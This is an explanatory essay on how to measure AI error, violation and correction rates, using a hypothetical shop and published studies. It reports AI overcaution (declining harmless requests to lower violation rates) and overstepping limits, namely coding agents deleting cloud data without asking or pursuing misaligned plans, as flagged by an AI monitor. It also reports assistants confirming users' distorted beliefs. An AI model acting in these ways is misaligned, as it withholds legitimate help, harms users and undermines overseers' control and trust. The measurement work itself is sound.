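| Severity | Missed lookup: 1. Wrong offer: 2. Unapproved payment: 3 |

The reviewer first checks the rule's condition and exceptions. If the rule doesn't apply, the reply is left out of the denominator. Otherwise the reviewer marks each required or forbidden act as a pass, a violation or, if the log lacks the evidence, "cannot tell". The kettle draft of 2 March passes on the lookup because the tool checked the delivery date, but the offer is a violation because the kettle had arrived 18 days earlier.

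The rule "return within 14 days" is still ambiguous. Suppose a customer's toaster arrives on 26 February, the customer asks to return it on 9 March, and the parcel reaches the shop on 14 March. The request came after 11 days and the parcel after 16, and the limit could apply to either. If the shop reviews 50 refunds and finds two clear violations and three that depend on this question, the violation rate is either 4% or 10%. A vote among reviewers would only show which reading is more popular, so whoever owns the rule has to choose one and record the date of the decision. Until then, the shop can report both rates, and it should not blame the AI for choosing a reasonable reading.

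Now suppose the shop extends the period to 21 days for requests made from 16 March. In March the tool states a return period in 200 replies:

| Period stated | 1–15 March | 16–31 March |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 114 | 20 |
| 21 days | 0 | 60 |
| 30 days | 6 | 0 |

Of the 200 replies, 26 (13%) are wrong under the rule in force on the day. A reviewer who applied the current rule to the whole month would count 140 (70%), and one who still had the old rule would count 66 (33%). The correct figure of 13% averages two very different rates, 5% before the change and 25% after it. The jump suggests that the tool was sometimes still using an old copy of the page. The shop would notice this only if it reported the two periods separately.

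### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's system cards report violations of its content rules mainly through a test set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built the set around cases its models did not yet handle well, and the conversations represent difficult examples from real use. AI graders check whether each reply breaks a policy. OpenAI repeatedly warns in these cards that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Like OpenAI's hallucination results on flagged conversations, the scores therefore do not measure prevalence.

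A model's violation rate on hard test cases can be very different from its rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the sexual-content policy in 5.2% of the hard cases, but OpenAI forecast violations in only about 0.07% of ordinary turns. That forecast was up from 0.05%, an increase the hard cases did not reveal, since Sol broke the policy slightly less often on them than GPT-5.5 did (5.2%, against 5.6%). Such forecasts cover only the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that actual violation rates should be lower, because other safeguards also operate in production.

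As with hallucinations, a model can lower its violation rate by declining more often, so developers also measure refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to a high share of harmful single requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. These results also come from evaluations rather than counts of real conversations.

OpenAI did publish estimates from real traffic in October 2025, but the best-known ones describe ChatGPT's users, not its mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show possible signs of a mental-health emergency or of heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates how far the October update reduced bad replies, meaning those that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The last column is a calculation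 from the published scores on hard cases:

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad replies, real traffic | Fall in bad replies, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, applied the first column to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million for each of the other two rows. The categories overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people twice. In the second row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. None of the figures is a share of conversations.

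All of them are rough, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the signs are so rare that even an accurate detector's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

To find how often ChatGPT gives a bad reply to someone in distress, a reader would need a further number:

share of all replies that are bad replies to distress = share of messages showing distress × share of those that get a bad reply

OpenAI published the first factor on the right but only the relative change in the second. For example, 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If 10% of those had received a bad reply before the update, that would be 5 in every 100,000 messages overall, and a 65% fall would leave 1.75. If the share had been 1%, which fits the published figures equally well, both numbers would be ten times smaller.

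The fall in bad replies also depends on who grades them and what they compare. Clinicians who rated replies to hard cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model than the one in the table. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Reporting by severity

A single violation rate gives a missed lookup the same weight as a refund sent to the wrong person. Minor faults are usually far more common, so they largely determine the rate.

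OpenAI's figures for AI coding work inside the company show by how much. Its monitor, an AI model, grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. For GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks:

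| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 53% |

The total number of flags fell by 30%, the same percentage as minor flags alone. If Astra's severe flags had doubled to 146 instead of halving, the total would still have fallen by 29%, and a reader who saw only the total would have had no reason to worry.

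Adding up weighted flags doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the weights. If a severe flag counts as much as 10 minor ones, Astra's score is about 32% better than Sol's. If it counts as much as 1,000, Astra's score is about 50% better. Publishing a rate for each severity level, with the number of cases it is based on, is simpler.

Severity levels need fixed definitions, or a change in grading will look like a change in behaviour. OpenAI says the levels in its recent cards are similar to those in earlier ones, but it increased the categories it tracks from 6 to 11 for Astra, so the monitor may now catch faults it used to miss.

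The shop would grade each violation by how much it harms the customer and how easily the shop can put it right. The shop also has to decide whether to grade the AI's mistake or its outcome. If an operator catches a draft that offers an invalid refund, the customer loses nothing, but the AI has made the same mistake as if the shop had sent the draft. Recording both the mistake and the outcome lets the shop judge the AI and the operators separately.

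Severe violations are also the hardest to count. At Astra's rate, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would probably contain one severe flag or none, so measuring them requires a much larger sample or a way to search for likely cases.

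## Corrections by operators and users

Someone has to grade the AI's output to count hallucinations or policy violations. Corrections seem easier to count, because operators and users make them during ordinary work and a company with good logs can count them every day. But people also change replies that were fine and leave errors uncorrected, so a correction rate depends on the people as well as on the AI.

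### Six kinds of event

Companies use the word "correction" for several different events, and each can happen when the AI has made no error:

| Event | Example from the shop | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit before sending | The operator changes "three" days to "ten" | The operator prefers a warmer tone |
| Rejection | The operator discards the draft and writes a new reply | The message needed no answer |
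| Takeover | The operator takes over a chat from the bot | The customer asked for a person |
| Retraction | The shop writes the next day to withdraw a promise | The facts changed after the chat |
| User dispute | The customer objects to the stated return period | The customer is mistaken |
| Repeat contact | The customer emails two days later | The parcel is late |

Edits and rejections can stop an error before the customer sees it, while retractions, disputes and repeat contacts come after the AI's answer has reached the customer. A rate that combines them mixes errors the shop stopped in time with errors it let through. It can also count one error twice, as with the kettle customer's email of 4 March, which was both a dispute and a repeat contact.

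### What the correction rate depends on

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that people correct, and *f* the share of sound outputs that people change anyway. The correction rate *C* is then:

C = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose 10% of the shop's drafts contain an error and operators change 20% of the sound ones. At first the operators correct 60% of the errors. A few months later they are busier, or trust the tool more, and correct only 20%:

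| Share of all drafts | d = 60% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 6% | 2% |
| Sound drafts changed | 18% | 18% |
| Correction rate | 24% | 20% |
| Errors sent uncorrected | 4% | 8% |

The tool is the same and twice as many errors reach customers, yet the correction rate has fallen from 24% to 20%. A manager who watches only that rate would think the tool had improved.

At this point the correction rate no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong, because operators change faulty and sound drafts equally often. It would be 20% whether the tool made no errors or got half its drafts wrong. If *d* fell below *f*, a tool that made more errors would have a lower correction rate.

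In principle, the shop can work backwards from the correction rate *C* to the error rate *e*, using *e* = (*C* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). With *C* = 24%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 20%, this gives the right answer of 10%. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. An estimate of 22% for *f* would give an error rate of about 5%, and an estimate of 18% would give about 14%.

The result also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by draft. The operator corrected one of the two false claims in the kettle draft, so half the errors were corrected if each claim is counted. If each draft is counted, the operator changed the only faulty one, so *d* is 100% and the count of remaining errors is zero, even though the customer still received the wrong return period. Claims are the safer unit when a draft can contain more than one error.

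### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a support tool at the technology company T-Tech. The tool suggests an operator's next step, such as sending a message or closing the chat. It carries out harmless steps itself and asks for approval when a step could affect the customer or the company. The operator either accepts the suggestion or does something else. These are the acceptance rates for one week:

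| Suggested step | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.73% |
| Close the chat | 84.81% |
| Send a message | 50.81% |

It would be easy to conclude that half of the suggested messages were wrong. To find out why operators rejected suggestions, Borovkov and colleagues took all 9,370 rejections from a four-day period and sorted them into seven groups, according to what the tool had suggested and what the operator did instead. Annotators read 100 rejections from each group, and the researchers scaled the results up to the whole set:

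| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The model made an error | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable | 37.2% |
| The model lacked information or abilities | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

With 100 rejections per group, each share could be off by up to about four percentage points through sampling alone.

Operators who rejected an acceptable suggestion often softened its wording, made an optional check first, or followed a different procedure that the company also allowed. The model sometimes lacked information because the customer had sent a photo, which a text-only model couldn't see. The model's errors included opening the wrong screen, ignoring the customer's latest question and trying to close the chat too early. The researchers estimate that up to about 26% of all rejections may have come from the way their software assembled the model's input, which sometimes left out important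 messages. T-Tech could prevent those rejections without changing the model.

The shares cover every kind of step. If they also held for messages alone, operators would have rejected about 21% of suggested messages because the model was wrong and 18% even though they were acceptable. These two numbers correspond to e·d and (1 − e)·f. The error rate for messages would then be at least 21%, but it could be much higher, because the annotators read only rejected suggestions and operators may also have accepted many bad ones. To measure the error rate, T-Tech would also have to grade a sample of accepted messages.

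T-Tech later let the tool act without approval when a second model, trained on the operators' decisions, estimated a high enough probability that an operator would accept the step. In a trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the tool completed 45% of sessions alone. The operators' active time fell from 227 to 139 seconds per customer. Reviewers who scored chats without knowing which system had handled them found no significant difference in quality.

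This kind of automation changes what a correction rate measures. Operators can't reject suggestions in sessions they don't see, so those sessions add nothing to the count of corrections, however many errors they contain. Operators now see only the sessions in which the second model was unsure, and they will probably reject more suggestions in those. The company's correction rate could therefore rise or fall depending only on whether it includes the automated sessions. The second model also learns from what operators accept, so if they habitually accept a certain error, the model will tend to let it through.

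### Measuring the size of an edit

Much of the research on edits comes from medicine, where AI tools draft visit notes, hospital summaries and replies to patients. A common measure is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* divides this distance by the length of the longer version to get a "percentage edited" that can be compared across documents of different lengths.

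Neither number measures how much an edit matters. Changing a 30-day return period to 14 days or "can" to "can't" takes two characters. Adding "Have a lovely weekend!" takes 23, counting the space before it. If the shop counted only edits above 5% of a reply's length, it would record many friendly closings and miss most corrected numbers. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often revise details such as names and medication doses, where a small change can alter the clinical meaning. They also turn paragraphs into bullet points and move text between headings, which produces a large edit distance even when every fact stays the same.

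Edit size also varies widely between reviewers. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 960 notes for which the vendor reported how many of the AI's words physicians had kept. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes untouched. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). A clinic that hired a few heavy editors would see its correction rate rise even if the AI's notes stayed the same.

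*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares content instead. It splits a clinician's own reply into sentences and uses an AI judge to check whether the draft has matching content for each one. Sentences with no match are expected additions, and draft content with no match is an expected deletion. The *content-level edit-F1* score combines the share of the clinician's content that the draft already has with the share of the draft that can stay. Changes of tone count for little under this method, but a missing greeting can count as much as a missing warning about side effects, so the shop would still need the severity levels it uses for policy violations.

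The reason for an edit matters even more than its size. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted a note and a clinician had edited it. They used a language model to split the changes into *atomic edits*, each the smallest change that serves a single purpose. They then classified edits by three questions:

- Does the edit change clinical content, or only style and layout?
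- If it changes content, does the information the AI had support the change?
- Would most clinicians want it, or does it reflect one person's habits?

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's information did not support. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. Such additions improve the note, but the AI could not have written them without guessing. When they trained models on partly synthetic edits of this kind without filtering them, the models produced more unsupported content.

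Unsupported additions and matters of taste both raise *f*. A doctor interviewed for *Editing with AI* (2025) said the AI's answer needed only minimal changes, "but I still change it to sound more natural for the patient." The shop could separate such edits from real corrections by asking operators to pick a reason from a short list. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard log entry that would store the reason alongside the exact change.

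### Errors that pass review

Clinicians reject or rewrite most AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of them and edited nearly all the ones they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York and found a 19.4% rate of use. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so drafts may have gone unused for reasons other than their quality.

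Low use does not mean that reviewers catch the errors in the drafts they do accept. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had an AI judge look for errors in 1,570 drafts written for clinicians at Stanford Health Care:

| | Drafts | Errors flagged | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician used the draft | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
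| Clinician discarded the draft | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Clinicians evidently preferred the better drafts, but the ones they used still contained errors. Chen and colleagues graded the drafts and not the replies that clinicians sent, so it is unknown how many of the 36 reached patients. The judge was also unreliable. In a set of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the judge found errors in 36. When the judge named a specific type of error, the physician agreed only 44% of the time.

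The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting. A few subtle faults, including failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common. This is plausible because omissions are hard to spot, but the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two cases in 132 drafts.

Planted errors give a more direct measure of *d*, because the researcher knows where every error is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

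| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If correcting an error means replacing it with the right answer, *d* was about 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced. Reading a mammogram is very different from checking a refund message, so the shop can't use these numbers as its own. But they show that trained professionals can miss most errors, and that a *d* of 20% is not implausibly low.

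*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which contained an error that nobody had planted. It described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. When six physicians each edited that draft, five removed the invented treatment and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but the same physicians left out the same items 21 times out of 36 when they wrote those notes by hand, so many of the omissions probably weren't errors.

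The shop could test this itself by adding 50 known errors to drafts and setting its software to block any of these errors that an operator tries to send. If operators fixed 30 of them, *d* would be about 60%. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because operators will catch a misspelt product name more often than a plausible but outdated return period. Real errors are also likely to be rarer than planted ones, and people who seldom see an error may stop looking for them.

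### Takeovers and repeat contact

When an AI talks to customers directly, an operator can take over the chat but can't edit the AI's messages before they arrive. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such takeovers on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 operators to supervise an AI that answered standard requests while they handled all other chats themselves, and 345 operators to handle every chat without the AI. The trial lasted 17 days. The data cover 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it, of which 5.8% were standard requests.

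On standard requests, the AI shortened chats by 16.8% and had no measurable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because operators could give them more attention.

The AI began 11,069 chats, and operators took over 65% of them. Monitoring software called in the operator when a request went beyond the AI's abilities (a technical takeover) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional takeover). Operators could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared each type with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish:

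| Type of chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical takeover | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional takeover | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Operator's own initiative | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The takeover rate of 65% is not an error rate. In a technical takeover, the AI may have said nothing false but received a request it couldn't handle, in which case passing the chat on was right. The software also triggered 81% of the takeovers, so a more sensitive setting would raise the rate even if the AI answered as before.

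A takeover doesn't guarantee a repair either. After emotional takeovers, operators replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than after other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators saw these chats as lost causes, because the software usually transferred them late, when the customer was already annoyed. Pay may also have contributed, since operators earned a quality bonus on chats they handled alone but a payment based only on volume for standard requests.

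The results by type are less certain than those for the whole trial, because Alibaba randomised operators rather than takeovers. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the operator and the request. They could not match on frustration that developed during the chat, so some of the 0.93-point drop probably reflects customers who would have been unhappy with a human operator too.

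Ratings and repeat contact can also give conflicting results. Customers whom the AI served without a human takeover gave much lower ratings than those served by people, but came back no more often. The researchers think these customers disliked the AI's style, but that it solved their problems about as well as people did. Only 17% of chats in the trial received a rating.

Repeat contact can be measured without asking customers to fill in a form, but it is common even without AI. Across all the chats in the data, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people had handled more than 98% of those chats from start to finish. This high starting level makes the measure insensitive to changes in the error rate. If 40% of customers come back after a sound answer and 70% after a wrong one, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% raises the repeat-contact rate only from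 43% to 46%.

Some customers give up without writing again, and others never find out that the answer was wrong. The shop should therefore compare the AI's repeat-contact rate with the rate for similar requests that operators handled.

### Complaints inside the conversation

Open assistants usually have no operator, so researchers look for corrections in what the user writes next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted each user message after the first in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M into one of six categories. Two are positive feedback and no feedback. The other four are negative feedback, in which the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing.

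The researchers first labelled 109 conversations by hand. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label far more. On fully labelled conversations, 61.1% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 35.9% of all feedback messages. At these rates, in a log with 100 feedback messages, it would correctly mark about 36, miss 64, and wrongly mark about 23 other messages as feedback.

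The amount of feedback found depends heavily on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues checked 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second user message of 30. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. The 34 conversations are a tiny sample, but most of the gap probably comes from how follow-up requests are treated. A user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" may mean that the first chart was incomplete, or may just be making the next request. An analyst who counts such requests as corrections will get a much higher rate.

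Even a clear complaint may reflect a user's preference rather than a fault in the response. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each piece should apply to every user who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% that way, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. On these figures, a count of all complaints would be about twice the count of those that point to a general fault.

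Users notice things that an AI judge misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models each rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once without it. An AI judge then compared the two rewrites without seeing the complaint. When only the rewrite based on the complaint fixed the problem, a good judge should prefer it. In real conversations, the judge did so in 34% of such cases for the larger model's rewrites and 54% for the smaller model's.

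These percentages are uncertain because another AI judge decided which rewrites had fixed the problem, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.24. An AI judge finding nothing wrong with an answer is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a user's complaint about it. The researchers also ran a more controlled test with errors they had deliberately put into good answers. Kappa there was 0.81, and the judge preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one.

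Some complaints are about correct answers. Users often object when an AI correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints while building a dataset of 186,000 labelled replies from WildChat to train a model that scores answers. When they corrected those 572 labels, the smaller version of the model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% when they left the labels unchanged.

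The 572 complaints make up only 0.3% of the dataset, so they would hardly affect an overall dispute rate, but they would badly distort a rate for safety refusals alone. The shop has the same problem with customers who dispute a correctly refused refund, and it should check those disputes against the rule before counting them as errors. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise the AI when it went along with an improper request, so praise can mislead too.

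### Errors that nobody reported

Reviewers and users each find only some of the errors, but the overlap between the errors they find can help estimate how many both missed. This method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose the shop's reviewers find 60 errors in one month's chats, and customers report 40 errors in the same chats. Twelve errors are on both lists. The reviewers therefore found 12 of the 40 errors that customers reported, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all errors, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. More generally:

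estimated total = (found by reviewers × found by users) ÷ found by both

The two lists together contain 88 different errors (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 remain undiscovered, for a total of 200. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With 9 errors in common, the estimated total would be 267, and with 15 it would be 160.

It also assumes that the two groups find errors independently, so that an error on the customers' list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the reviewers' list. This is often untrue. Imagine that the chats really contain 400 errors, of which 100 are obvious and 300 subtle:

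| | Errors | Found by reviewers | Found by users | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the shop would again estimate 200 errors, half the true number. Both groups are better at finding obvious errors, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce. The overlap also grows if reviewers use complaints to choose which chats to read. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 30, the estimate would fall to 80.

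Dependence can also push the estimate up. Suppose reviewers read drafts containing 200 errors before the shop sends them. They find 60 of the errors and the shop fixes 30 of those, so 170 reach customers. If customers report one in five, they report 34, including 6 of the 30 that the reviewers found but the shop did not fix. The estimate is then 60 × 34 ÷ 6 = 340, far above the true total of 200, because customers could not report the errors that the shop had fixed.

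False reports cause a similar problem. If 10 of the 40 customer reports in the first example were complaints about correct answers, and none of them was on the reviewers' list, the estimate should have been 150 instead of 200. Before comparing the two lists, the shop has to check each report and make sure that both lists cover the same chats.

Splitting errors by type can reduce the bias. For the obvious errors in the table, the formula correctly gives 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100. It can't estimate the number of subtle errors, because customers reported none of them.

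## Choosing which conversations to review

To count errors that nobody reported, someone has to read conversations that nobody complained about. Few companies can read them all, so the rates they can estimate depend on how they choose which ones to read.

Complaints, low ratings and flags from an AI judge are useful for finding faults to fix. They can't show how common faults are across all conversations, because they mostly pick out conversations where something seemed to go wrong.

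### Complaints and ratings

Very few users rate responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, so the users who do rate are not typical.

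Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations and receives 1,000 thumbs-down and 900 thumbs-up. At least two very different situations would produce those numbers:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Customers who then press thumbs-down | 10% | 2% |
| Sound conversations | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Customers who then press thumbs-up | 1% | 1.8% |

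In both cases, 53% of ratings are negative, but the prevalence is 10% in one and 50% in the other. The shop has two counts and three unknowns (the prevalence and the two response rates), so more ratings of the same kind would not show which prevalence is correct.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this problem on a public dataset. It treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics and outcomes than others. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside knowledge of the response rates were off by 22 to 33 points. With rough knowledge of those rates, the best model was off by 4 to 13 points, which is still far too imprecise to measure a fault that affects 3% of conversations.

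Users sometimes give high ratings to conversations with serious faults. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reviewer who read only low-rated chats would miss most of them. The share of risky conversations in the rated set also rose over a year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude or the people giving feedback had changed.

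Pinterest has the same difficulty with images that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest staff explain that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that the prevalence of violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

A judge's flags don't depend on users' moods, but having people check every flag removes false alarms without finding the conversations the judge missed. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations before a larger one graded the rest, and found that the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A rate calculated only from the conversations that passed the screen would therefore be at least a tenth too low.

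### Three ways to draw a sample

In a *simple random sample*, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled conversations with a fault estimates the prevalence. The drawback is that reviewers spend most of their time on conversations without faults when faults are rare. At a prevalence of 3%, reviewers who read 1,000 conversations find about 30 with faults, which is few to learn from.

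To draw a *stratified sample*, the shop divides the conversations into groups, or strata, such as flagged and unflagged, and picks conversations at random from each. It can read a larger share of the group where it expects faults. A *risk-weighted sample* instead gives each conversation its own chance of selection, which rises with a risk score from the judge.

Both of these designs over-represent faulty conversations on purpose, and the shop has to undo that afterwards. It does so by giving each reviewed conversation an *inverse-probability weight*, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. A conversation that had a 1-in-10 chance stands for ten conversations, itself and nine like it that nobody read. The estimate is then:

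prevalence = total weight of faulty reviewed conversations ÷ total weight of all reviewed conversations

The weights work only if the shop knows every conversation's chance of selection, so it should store that number when it draws the sample. Every conversation also needs a chance above zero, because otherwise nothing in the sample would represent it. Chats that a manager picked because they looked interesting meet neither condition.

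### 100,000 conversations

Suppose a judge flags 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged ones and 500 of the rest:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Found faulty | 200 (40%) | 5 (1%) |
| Weight of each | 10 | 190 |
| Estimated faulty in the group | 2,000 | 950 |

Pooling the two samples gives 205 faults in 1,000 conversations, or 20.5%. That number describes nothing except the shop's decision to read equal numbers from each group. With the weights, the estimate is 2,950 faulty conversations out of 100,000, or 2.95%. The judge only sorted the conversations here, and the reviewers decided which were faulty, so the judge's mistakes don't bias the estimate. (Using the judge's flags as the count, and correcting for its errors, is a different method.)

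The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of random sampling. For a stratified sample, it is the square root of a sum with one term per group. Each term is the group's share of all conversations, squared, times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the fault rate found in the group and n is the number reviewed:

√(0.05² × 0.40 × 0.60/500 + 0.95² × 0.01 × 0.99/500) ≈ 0.0044

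The standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 3.8%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have had a standard error of about 0.54 points.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty (94% of the sum under the root) comes from the unflagged group, although it contains only a third of the estimated faults. Each fault that reviewers find there stands for 190 conversations, so finding six instead of five would have raised the estimate by 0.19 percentage points. One more fault among the flagged conversations would have raised it by only 0.01. Finding 200 faults in 500 flagged conversations puts that group's total at roughly 1,800 to 2,200, while finding five in 500 unflagged ones is consistent with a total of about 300 to 2,200.

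### How to divide the reviews

Reviews do the most good in groups that are large and where the verdicts vary. The best split, which statisticians call *Neyman allocation*, gives each group a number of reviews in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)). For the shop this means about 206 flagged and 794 unflagged conversations:

| Design (1,000 reviews) | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
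| Best split | 206 | 794 | 0.38 points |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.44 points |
| In proportion to group size | 50 | 950 | 0.46 points |
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 950 | 0.54 points |
| Mostly flagged | 900 | 100 | 0.95 points |

A simple random sample would need about 2,000 reviews to match the best split. Reviewing mostly flagged chats, as many teams would be tempted to do, finds the most faults but gives the worst estimate of how many there are. Ignoring the judge altogether gives a much better estimate.

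The best split depends on fault rates that the shop doesn't know until it has done the reviews. It has to guess them from last month's figures or the judge's scores, and a bad guess can make its estimates less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those each method selected, usually a quarter of the total. Three datasets record which of two AI answers people preferred. A fourth covers 19 question-answering systems and records whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

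A judge's scores can help choose which items people label and adjust the estimate once the labels are in. Most earlier comparisons mixed up these two uses. Liu and colleagues separated them by changing one while holding the other fixed, and compared the methods by their squared error, averaged over many repeated samples.

Sorting items into ten groups by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size brought most of the benefit. On the preference datasets, skipping the groups raised the squared error by 7% to 62%. After grouping, even the best possible linear adjustment, calculated from labels a real team would not have, reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Adjustments helped considerably when there were no groups, so grouping and adjustment use much the same information from the scores.

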